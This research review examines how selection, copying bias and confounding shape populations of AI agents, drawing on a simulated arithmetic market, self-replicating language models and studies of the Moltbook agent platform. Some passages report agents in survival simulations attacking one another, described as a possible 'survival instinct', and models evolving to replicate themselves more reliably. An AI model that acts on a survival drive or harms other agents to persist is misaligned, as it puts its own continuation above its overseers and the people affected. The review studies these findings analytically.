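Cloning an AI agent's folder copies it exactly, but if the owner asks a language model to write a new version of the agent's personality file, the model may tend to add caveats or lengthen the text. If each rewrite makes the file 10% longer, it will be about 2.6 times its original length after ten rewrites, even if nobody prefers long files.

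This bias appears as a transmission term that is consistently above or below zero. Copies differ from their parents in the same direction, whether or not the parents were popular. The best check is a control population in which agents vary and inherit as usual, but the experimenter chooses at random which to copy and remove. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran such a control alongside their two markets. Similarly, *Selection for long and short sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster* discarded every genetic change that also appeared in the control flies.

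### Snapshots of the survivors

Many platform datasets are drawn from the accounts that are active today. Suppose a researcher finds in June that 80% of the accounts surviving from January post on a fixed schedule. If 80% of January's accounts posted on a schedule, the schedule made no difference. If only 40% did, scheduled accounts survived at six times the rate of the others. The June snapshot is the same in both cases because it leaves out the accounts that failed. This omission matters on Moltbook, where most registered accounts never became regular posters.

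Account age causes a similar error. Old accounts have more karma than new ones partly because they have had longer to collect it, so a snapshot would link karma with survival even if karma had no effect. A warning sign is a trait that is more common among older accounts but does not predict which accounts opened in the same week will stay active. To avoid this error, researchers can list all accounts opened in a given week, record their traits at that time, and follow each one until it becomes inactive.

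### Owners and models as hidden causes

A trait may also spread because it happens to accompany something else that gets agents copied. Suppose 100 agents run on two models, 50 on each. Agents on the newer model leave 1.4 copies on average and those on the older one leave 0.6, whatever their instructions. Of the 50 agents with a short-answer instruction, 40 run on the newer model. Agents with the instruction then leave 1.24 copies on average and the others 0.76, which gives a selection term of +0.12. The instruction becomes more common, but only because most of the agents that have it run on the newer model. When agents with and without the instruction are compared on the same model, the difference in copies is zero.

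Biologists face the same problem when they explain why one species replaces another. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* gives the example of gray squirrels that drive red squirrels to extinction because individual gray squirrels are better foragers. The extinction results from competition between individuals, not between species. Similarly, a persona may appear to outcompete its rivals when the real competition is between model providers on price.

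Owners are harder to control for than models because one person may run many agents with the same files. If someone with 30 agents stops paying the bills, 30 agents with the same instruction disappear together. A researcher who counts agents would record 30 failures of the instruction, even though they all result from one person's decision. In the data, removals cluster by date and owner, and the instruction's apparent effect shrinks or disappears when the researcher counts each owner once.

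Statistical adjustment works only for causes that the researcher has recorded. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* discusses work that uses counterfactuals to interpret the Price equation causally. For agents, the relevant counterfactual is how many copies the same agent would have left with a different instruction. Researchers can estimate this in an experiment by randomly assigning the instruction among agents with the same model and owner.

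### The records needed

Separating these explanations requires five kinds of record for each unit, whether it is an agent, a file or a post.

| Record | What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Parentage | The parent or parents of each copy | Calculating fitness and the transmission term |
| Trait | Its value in parent and copy, with the model version and owner | Measuring copying bias and comparing like with like |
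| Birth | The date and manner of creation | Following a full group from the start and telling clones from newcomers |
| Removal | The date and cause of each end | Separating failure of the trait from an owner's departure or an outage |
| Exposure | Who could see or copy the unit, and for how long | Separating variants that people or agents rejected from those they never saw |

Parentage is the hardest to obtain. Nettle notes that the equation requires complete, one-way links from ancestors to descendants. If two agents reply to each other and end up sounding alike, each is both parent and offspring of the other. Treating individual posts as the unit solves the direction problem, since a post can only influence later ones. But a post may draw on hundreds of earlier posts, and Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that something with too many parents effectively has none.

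Researchers should set a rule in advance for when an account counts as removed, because a silent account may be dead, paused or waiting for its owner to renew a subscription. Exposure records should include platform-wide events as well as individual views. If a site edits the checklist that its agents follow, or changes which posts it puts at the top of the feed, researchers should record the date. Otherwise they could mistake a post that spread because the site showed it to everyone for one that agents preferred to copy.

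## Testing selection in a controlled population of agents

Researchers who build their own population of agents can keep all of these records and run a control in which chance alone decides which agents get copied. Pilgrim and colleagues did both in October 2026, and their simulated market is the cleanest demonstration so far that selection can change how AI agents behave. Each population had 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

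### Two markets and a control

Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 and tokens were free. In the token market, errors were free but each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they chose a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction allowed changes to structure, constraints and framing without favoring any direction. The new agent also started with 1,000 units.

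Under these rules, a typical founder in either market would run out of money in about five rounds. An agent in the accuracy market had to get 80% of its problems right to break even, and the founders averaged 37%, for an expected loss of about 215 units a round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the founders averaged 309.

The agents could not deliberately adapt to the rules because they had no information about the payments or bankruptcy, no feedback on their answers and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either. Since an agent's prompt never changed during its life, a lasting shift in the population's behavior had to come from removing some agents and copying others.

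In the neutral condition, agents did the same arithmetic without payments. Each round, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of problems.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
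| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The inherited material is English text, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". In the token market they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

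### Why the control matters

Selection does not account for the whole rise from 37% to 94%, because accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral control, where the experimenters copied agents at random. One possible reason is that the model tends to elaborate when it rewrites a prompt, and more elaborate prompts lead to longer working and more correct answers. The accuracy market finished only 27 points above the control. The token market finished 57 points below the control, though only 27 below its own starting point, so selection there may have had to overcome a bias toward higher accuracy.

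Pilgrim and colleagues report that the rise in the control was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.039 before correction for multiple tests and 0.117 after, against the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction matters because they ran 12 tests, and if there were no real effects, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that the rewriting was unbiased, since ten runs could easily miss a moderate bias. But any bias in the rewriting affects both the markets and the control, so the comparison between them does not depend on whether the rewriting was biased.

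For that comparison, pairing each of the ten runs in one condition with each of the ten in another gives 100 pairs. The accuracy-market run had higher final accuracy than the control in 84 pairs, counting ties as half (corrected p = 0.041). The token-market run had lower accuracy than the control in 96 pairs and lower token use in all 100. The accuracy-market run used more tokens than the control in only 67 pairs, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.212). Token use in the accuracy market rose significantly from its starting level, but it also rose in the control, so Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute the increase to selection.

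The control may overstate the bias in the accuracy market, where the experimenters replaced fewer than half as many agents, so the prompts went through fewer rewrites. The low turnover also makes the 94% harder to interpret, because with about 18 replacements in a whole run, most of the gain could have come from removing weak founders and copying strong ones, with later rewrites adding little. The prompts and transcripts are public, so other researchers can check whether the later prompts outperformed the best founders. If they did not, the experiment shows selection among existing variants but little cumulative improvement.

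The family trees show that chance can eliminate many lineages in a population this small. In the control, where agents were removed and copied at random, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived. In the token market, eight of the ten runs ended with every agent descended from one founder. This never happened in the control, even though turnover was almost the same. When one founder's descendants take over, any wording in its prompt unrelated to saving tokens spreads too, so a single run could not show which instructions mattered.

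### Bias in the rewriting model

Earlier experiments of this kind lacked a neutral control. Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, gave 30 agents one-sentence personality descriptions and had them play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Agents produced offspring in proportion to their winnings. For about one offspring in 20, a language model reworded the parent's description to make it slightly more cooperative or more selfish. In one of ten trials, the share of cooperative moves rose from about 0.2 to over 0.7 and then fell to about 0.1. Without a control, the effects of selection, rewording and drift are hard to tell apart. Pilgrim and colleagues note a similar gap in a later experiment with a donor game.

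Language models can be strongly biased in how they rewrite programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly modify short programs for controlling an agent on a grid, and accepted every valid change so that there was no selection. In 87% of 150 chains of 300 successive changes, the models produced fewer than 20 different program structures. A conventional method that replaces a random part of the program produced about 143.

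The strength of the bias depended on the model and, in ways that were hard to predict, on the wording of the request. When Gurkan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for "exploratory modifications", it produced an average of 140 structures per chain. A request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed with a single structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225. These results come from a very small programming language and don't measure what the programs did, but they show that a neutral control has to use the same model and the same rewriting instruction as the population under study. They also make repeated runs harder to use as evidence, because ten populations that independently arrive at similar prompts may have done so under the same selection or because the same model rewrote all of them.

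### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

Agents in the token market were neither penalized for wrong answers nor directly rewarded for them. Accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use. The correlation was 0.82 among the 1,751 agents in the three conditions and 0.78 in the neutral control alone, so selection did not create it. The experimenters had switched off the model's extended thinking, so it had to do its working in the answer itself, and an agent whose prompt forbade working had to guess a ten-digit number.

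Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also moves the other. Suppose an agent's fitness depends only on the tokens it uses, t, so that w = a − bt. For accuracy, q, the selection term in the Price equation is then:

Cov(w, q)/w̄ = −b Cov(t, q)/w̄

If agents that use more tokens are also more accurate, this is negative, although accuracy appears nowhere in the payment rule.

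The link between length and accuracy is well established for this kind of task. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts that shortened answers, for example by setting word limits or asking for bullet points or replies in Chinese. On a benchmark of harder mathematics questions, almost all the prompts fell on one curve relating length to accuracy. GPT-4o got 81% right, averaging 586 tokens, when told to think step by step, and 42% right, averaging 10 tokens, when told to give only the answer. For most questions, the model failed when its response was below a minimum length, whatever the style.

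GPT-4o still got 79% right with 222 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations, so a mild charge on tokens might remove padding without reducing accuracy much. The charge in the simulated market was heavier, and it still put pressure on agents to write less after accuracy had collapsed. Even in the final round, the average agent used 160 tokens and lost 60 units per answer.

The correlation between token use and accuracy can reverse when owners choose between models instead of prompts. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 78.9% with about 379 tokens per answer, with a version trained to reason at length, which scored 72.2% with about 6,066. Limiting the reasoning version to 1,024 tokens reduced its score to 53.5%. An owner using the reasoning version would therefore lose accuracy by shortening its answers but gain accuracy by switching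 to Phi-4. So the side effects of charging for tokens depend on whether prompts or choices of model are spreading.

### Limits of the simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The two markets differ in both the fine and the token charge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. The agents never traded, talked or imitated each other. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, which searches for good solutions by repeatedly copying and altering the best ones.

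The buyer in the token market also kept paying 100 units for answers that were wrong nine times in ten. A customer who checked the answers would leave, so accuracy would affect an agent's income. The result is most relevant to work that nobody checks, where owners still pay for every token. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges for both errors and tokens. They also expect correlated traits to appear elsewhere, for example in models trained to win human approval.

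The copying rule is a larger difference between the experiment and a live platform. The experimenters always removed losing prompts and used profitable ones to replace them. On Moltbook, an owner may keep an unpopular agent running for months, and someone who admires a successful agent usually cannot see its instruction files. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change prompts when success determines which ones get copied, but it cannot show that success determines this on Moltbook.

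### Selection without a ranking

A second experiment used a less direct copying rule. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used tiny language models of about 27,000 parameters that had memorized the text of a program. When prompted, a model wrote out the program, and running it trained a new model on the same text. Writing errors served as mutations. Each model had the same computing budget and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. The first model had enough left for 24, but only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, and most of the others did not work.

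Hintze drew each generation of up to 100 models at random from all the offspring, without ranking the parents, so a model could increase its share only by leaving more working offspring. Within 16 generations, the rate of exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92%, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate. The experiment used a single population and had no neutral control, but the mutations measurably improved exact copying. The first model made 2 exact copies out of 24, the first carrier of one mutation made 12 out of 21, and the first carrier of both made 21 out of 25.

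In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. As in the token market, selecting only for economy produced models that were economical but useless.

Traits that selection ignores can also decay even when they aren't correlated with a selected trait. In another test, Hintze followed a line of models that carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, with no reward for knowing them. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions. This loss was slower than in the token market, where selection on token use lowered accuracy within 25 rounds.

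### Inherited behavior or a response to the prompt

Simulations in which agents starve and reproduce resemble natural evolution more than an arithmetic market does, but the changes seen in them may have nothing to do with inheritance. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack one another. Agents died when their food ran out. When each agent needed 2 units of food per turn, two runs had 11 and 12 trades. There were 29 trades at 5 units, but only 8 at 7 units, where the population collapsed within 20 turns. Pasichnyk compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which says that performance is best under moderate stress. A separate run that let agents reproduce had no attacks, compared with 76 in one of the survival runs.

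Selection on inherited behavior cannot explain either result. Agents in the survival runs had no offspring, so at most there was sorting as some of them died. In the reproduction run, 17 attempts produced three offspring. The 16 founders had no parents to inherit behavior from, and they did not attack anyone either. Offspring inherited scores for attributes such as strength and charisma, but no strategies. Pasichnyk attributes the behavior to what the model had learned in training and lists the lack of "cross-generation learning" as a limitation. Each turn, an agent's prompt included its remaining food and health, so a hungry agent received a different prompt from a well-fed one and could respond immediately.

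The peak at moderate pressure is uncertain because Pasichnyk ran most settings only once. Five runs with a food requirement of 2 units and the same number of resource sites, using two versions of the program, produced 0, 4, 11, 12 and 37 trades. A single run with 29 trades is well within that range. The reproduction run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions, any of which could have reduced fighting.

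A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how often agents attack each other. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents with little energy next to each other where there was no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt also described the agent as a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with either prompt. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct acquired from human writing. Whether or not they are right, the prompt told the agents that they would die without energy and could kill others to take theirs, whereas the agents in the simulated market had no information about bankruptcy.

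*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to a test of selection because its agents inherit personality scores that appear in their prompts. When an agent reproduces, each score has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. If agreeable agents left more offspring, agreeableness could spread. The study compares how long populations survived, what texts they created and how they behaved under different conditions. To detect selection, researchers would also need to compare parents' scores with how many offspring they had, and repeat the runs with parents chosen at random.

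In a common garden experiment, biologists raise organisms from different environments in the same conditions to separate inherited differences from immediate responses. Researchers could do the same with agents by taking survivors and their descendants from a harsh run, clearing their memories, and placing them with copies of the founders where food is plentiful. If the two groups behaved alike, the earlier difference was a response to scarcity. The simulated market included this test, because in any round agents in the accuracy and token markets received the same problem and no information about which market they were in. The difference between 94% and 10% therefore had to come from the prompts they had inherited.

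## Checking who acts and who stays on a live platform

In the simulated market, Pilgrim and colleagues knew that the model had written every answer and that every removal followed from an empty balance. On Moltbook, a post may come from an agent on its timer, from an owner who told the agent what to write, or from a simple script that uses no language model. The public data also do not show why an account goes silent. Until researchers can determine what produced the posts and why accounts go silent, differences in success between accounts may only reflect differences between their owners.

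### Timing as a sign of who is acting

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish those an agent made on its own from those its owner prompted. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner's prompts come whenever the owner has time or an idea. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the coefficient is 0.09. If another agent's gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.8 and the coefficient is 1.4.

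Li applied this to Moltbook's first two weeks, using posts but not comments and ignoring gaps of under a second. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed the 15.3% of scored accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. None of the six viral themes Li traced, including Crustafarianism, began with an account in the autonomous class. Li concluded that the posts that made the site famous were mostly human performances.

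These percentages leave out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. They also depend on automatic agents posting evenly, which they often don't. The agents in this table are invented, and only the second needs a person to prompt it.

| Posting pattern | Coefficient | Class |
|---|---|---|
| About every 4 hours | 0.09 | Autonomous |
| Whenever the owner has an idea (gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours) | 1.4 | Human-influenced |
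| Wakes every 30 minutes and posts at one check in ten, at random | 0.95 | Mixed |
| Every 4 hours for ten gaps, then every 30 minutes for forty | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Every 4 hours for 54 gaps, plus one gap of 44 hours | 1.1 | Human-influenced |
| Bursts of 20 posts two seconds apart, with 4 hours between bursts | 4.3 | Human-influenced |

The third agent follows the ordinary heartbeat loop. If it posts with probability p at each check, its coefficient is √(1 − p), so it scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. The method detects regular posting, so it can miss an agent that wakes regularly but posts at only some of its checks.

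Many real agents probably changed pace as the fourth agent did. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook switched from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks that Li studied.

The method can also misclassify scheduled posts as autonomous. If an owner schedules the same advertisement for every morning, the agent gets a low coefficient even though it decides nothing. One cluster Li found, 156 posts about minting a crypto token, was 64% autonomous by this measure.

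The time of day when posts appear is a cruder clue. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that 54.8% of early posts fell within the same six hours of the day, compared with 25% if posts were spread evenly. The pattern could come from owners at their keyboards or from laptops that are asleep at night, since a heartbeat runs only while the machine is awake.

### The restart as a natural experiment

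Li had no accounts with known operators to check the classes against, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' X profiles showed any association with timing, so Li used an outage as the main test. Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database exposed. When it returned, it had reset every agent's login token, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that owners who were actively prompting their agents would reconnect first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

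But Li also reports nearly the opposite. From 3 to 6 February, just after the restart, the autonomous share was 47.9%, up from 9.2% before and during the outage. Li's explanation is that timer-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators did. Both patterns could be real if one covers hours and the other days, but the two explanations contradict each other.

The dates of the outage are also in doubt. Li puts its length at 44 hours but gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart, from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February. Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was down by Li's dates. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit both those posts and the 44 hours. If so, the six hours that Li examined began a day after agents had started to return.

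The outage alone may have produced the result. The method Li describes removes gaps of under a second but not the gap left by the outage. The fifth agent in the table posts at regular intervals, but one 44-hour interruption is enough to move it into the human-influenced class. Any account active both before and after the outage would tend to score as irregular, and the accounts that posted soon after the restart probably included many of these. Li warns that the study took less than three weeks and may contain errors.

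### Scripts that look irregular

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still active at the end of their 40-day crawl. For 99 of them it was above 0.7, which they class as irregular. Yet 26% of the gaps between these accounts' actions were shorter than a second. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. The irregularity comes from programs that send a burst of messages and then wait, like the last agent in the table.

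Unlike Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, kept sub-second gaps, and looked only at the most active accounts. Their result therefore does not show how many of Li's 5,387 irregular accounts were scripts, but it does show that irregular timing is poor evidence that a person runs an account. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's coefficient for the safer inference, treating regular timing as consistent with automation.

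Moltbook's own checks can also give wrong results. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, with 19% of the gaps between them under a second. Moltbook suspended it for failing a test meant to show that an account is an AI, then soon reinstated it.

Even a perfect detector of automation would not show that an agent acts for itself. Lee, Bu and colleagues require the agent to be the main decision-maker, and much of the automated activity on Moltbook involves no decision. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) found that 63.7% of the accounts that posted between the launch and 29 March published only commands for minting and managing crypto tokens. A typical command is 78 characters of code, which a script could produce without a language model.

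Agents that do converse are harder to judge. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the owner's files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, so the agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. Some owners give their agents much more latitude than others, but outsiders cannot see how much because the system prompts are hidden, as *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out. Ayan concludes that the public data are not enough to distinguish autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate.

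If some owners volunteered their agents' private session logs, researchers could check whether a timer or a message from the owner had started each run. Matching those logs to the public timestamps would supply the known cases that Li's method lacks.

### Many accounts, few owners

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. That average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because the site did not limit how fast someone could register accounts at the time. One person could have created millions with a simple loop, and a few such loops could account for most of the total. The site also had no way to check whether an account ran on AI.

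Zerhoudi and colleagues found a very different pattern in data that run to 9 March. They counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and only eight of these had more than one agent. They conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms. Wiz's count covered different accounts because it included every registered agent, even those that never posted. But Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion also depends on each X account belonging to a different person, and someone who wanted many agents could have opened a separate account for each. They report that 71% of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and that the median account had no followers.

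The agents' names also suggest that some were created in batches. Among 22,020 early agents, Li found 6,823 in groups of three or more that shared a base name, including 167 variations on "coalition_node". Some of these groups may be coincidental, since another popular base name was "Gpt".

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one owner runs and passes off as independent. They can make a variant look successful when nobody else has chosen it. If an owner registers 1,000 accounts with the same instruction files, a count of agents will include 1,000 copies of that variant, even though it has not done better than any rival. If 50 of those accounts upvote one another, each of their posts gets 49 votes without any outsider's approval. Sybil accounts also reduce the number of independent observations. If each owner's accounts all started and stopped together, the 1.5 million agents Wiz reported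 would provide only 17,000 independent observations, one per owner.

On 5 February, four accounts flooded Moltbook with comments. They wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data up to that day, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. After that day they almost stopped commenting. Li infers that one person controlled all four, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against a single operator. A researcher who measured success by number of comments would have concluded that the platform's four most successful agents had failed at once, even though one person may have just switched off a script.

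Votes from the first days are also unreliable because, until early on 1 February, anyone who found the exposed key could edit any post on the site without logging in. Wiz warns that this casts doubt on the posts, votes and karma scores from that period.

### How many agents stop

Zerhoudi and colleagues observed 120,852 agents, of which 53,809 posted or commented at least five times. By the end of the 40-day crawl, 49,891 of these (92.7%) had been silent for more than two days, the study's definition of "stopped". A later summary in the same paper gives 96.5% without mentioning a minimum number of actions. That figure fits the full set of 120,852 agents, since it would leave about 4,230 still active, slightly more than the 3,918 among agents with at least five actions.

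Two days is such a short silence that an agent that posts once a week would usually count as stopped. Zerhoudi and colleagues' comparison with Reddit is also loose. They cite research in which Reddit communities kept 50 to 60% of new users beyond the first week, but by that measure an agent that joined in January and stopped in early March would count as kept.

Price and colleagues measured each account's lifespan, from its first recorded action to its last, during the first 12 days. The median was 2.48 minutes. About 24% of accounts lasted a day and 13% lasted three days. Nearly half acted only once, which gives them a lifespan of zero. The earliest accounts lasted 85 hours on average and the latest 0.7 hours. Much of that difference is an artifact, because an account that joined on the final day could not have lasted longer than a day. Survival analysis, the usual method for such data,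 avoids this problem by treating accounts still active at the end as incomplete records instead of as accounts that have stopped.

A minority of agents are very persistent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) covers a 15-day window in which 13.1% of authors were active every day and the most prolific author published 6,384 posts.

The data behind *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, extend to 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. From June, their crawler caught only about 85% of new posts, but that loss is much too small to explain the fall. By October, the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. So most of the posts probably came from agents that had joined months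 earlier.

### Whether any trait predicts staying

When nine agents in ten leave, even a modest difference in who stays could change the population a good deal, but the departures alone are not evidence of such a difference. Owners switch agents off because the model costs money or the novelty has worn off, and some may never have reconnected their agents after the token reset. No published study appears to have tested whether an inherited trait predicts how long a Moltbook agent stays active. Even if a study found such a trait, that would establish only sorting unless the agents that stayed were also copied more.

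Li comes close to such a test. Of 629 accounts in the autonomous class during the first days, 75.4% posted nothing in the following period. Li gives no matching figure for irregular accounts, so regular accounts may have left at a higher, lower or equal rate. Even with that figure, the coefficient would bias the comparison, because accounts tend to look more regular over short periods. When Li extended the observation from ten days to 14, the autonomous share fell by 4.7 percentage points as accounts that had seemed regular turned out not to be. Leaving early would therefore make an agent more likely to look autonomous.

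*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes. This change in activity does not show that agents with more upvotes stay on the platform longer.

Ayan's data show the clearest difference between kinds of agent. On 9 February, minting and other token commands made up 96% of all posts. These commands then largely levelled off, and by March conversational posts were appearing at about the same daily rate. Ayan's curves count posts, not surviving accounts, so they don't show that conversational agents outlasted minting agents. Part of the shift happened within accounts. Of 2,436 agents that both minted and conversed and were active for at least a week, 59% moved toward conversation and 19% toward minting. Ayan suggests that owners may have given these agents new tasks, perhaps because minting had become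 less rewarding. Owners who claimed their tokens and left would also have contributed to the curve, without any competition between the two kinds of agent.

De Marzo and colleagues' crawl is public and continuously updated, so a researcher could test for selection directly by following all the agents that first posted in a given month and comparing how long those with and without some trait stayed active. The trait would have to be one that a copy could inherit, and posts are a poor guide to such traits. *MoltNet* found that agents' posts matched their stated personas only weakly, and that the match got worse the more the agents interacted. The researcher would therefore also need some owners to share their agents' instruction files.

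Group size is another difficulty. The February groups are large, with 73,750 agents posting for the first time on 9 February alone, but they include many minting accounts and an unknown number of Sybils. Groups from late 2026 would be small, with 900 members a month at 30 new agents a day. If half of those members had the trait, and 12% of that half were still active at the end of the study compared with 8% of the others, the difference would be about two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish it from chance.

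## Testing whether engagement favours some agents over others

Engagement means the upvotes, comments and follows that an agent or its posts receive. For engagement to drive selection, agents with some inherited trait must receive more of it than others. The extra engagement must make them more visible or keep them running longer, and that must lead to more copies of them. Since Moltbook's software does not copy popular agents, the last step depends on people or other agents deciding to copy what they have seen.

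If each stage affects only the next and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between the trait and the number of copies is the product of the three separate correlations. One weak correlation therefore makes the overall correlation weak, and if any of the three is zero, engagement does not favour agents with the trait. With correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the product is 0.02, and a researcher would need about 10,000 agents to distinguish that from zero.

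### Whether inherited traits attract engagement

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. All 13 followed the same checklist: answer comments, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, upvote and follow what they liked, and post if they had something to say.

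One agent kept OpenClaw's default files. Four others had different personalities in SOUL.md, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md. The rules determined whether an agent acted freely or checked each action first, and whether it kept its memory between sessions.

| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities entered |
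|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Personality (four agents) | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules (four agents) | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

Personality had the largest effect on length and disagreement. An agent called Oracle, instructed to speak rarely, averaged 9 words, while one called Explainer averaged 261. The agents could not edit their own SOUL.md, so these differences came from text that a clone would inherit.

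The experiment used only one agent per configuration, so it cannot show how much two agents with identical files would have differed. Chance is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference in length, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. The prompt that started each session also varied. It told the default agent to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" but told the agents on other models only to "engage with the platform", so the comparison between models includes a difference in wording.

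All of these measurements describe what the agents did. Wilson and colleagues use "topic engagement" to mean the number of communities an agent took part in, and they did not report the votes or comments agents received. Their experiment therefore shows that inherited text changes behavior on a live platform, but not that any personality is more popular than another.

Data from the whole site suggest that Explainer might do better than Oracle. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer received any comment or upvote, compared with 84.8% of posts with 500 words or more. But many of the shortest posts were probably commands for minting crypto tokens, which made up 57.2% of all posts in *MoltNet*'s data from the first month. The gap may therefore be partly due to the difference between commands and conversation, and may not show much about how terse and talkative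 agents compare. Length was also almost unrelated to how many upvotes a post received, with a correlation of 0.063.

The result may also depend on which kind of engagement a researcher counts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that a Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes on average, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, agents with negative karma still averaged 63 comments per post. A provocative personality could therefore succeed if comments get agents noticed but fail if votes do.

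Researchers could test this step directly by running several accounts for each personality, all with the same model and session prompt, and recording the responses each account gets.

### Cumulative advantage

Who wrote a post is the best predictor of whether it receives engagement. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this by lift, a ratio in which 1 means no association. Lift was 7.96 for the author's karma, 7.61 for the author's follower count and 4.5 for the post's word count. Posts by agents with karma above 1,000 received engagement 95.8% of the time.

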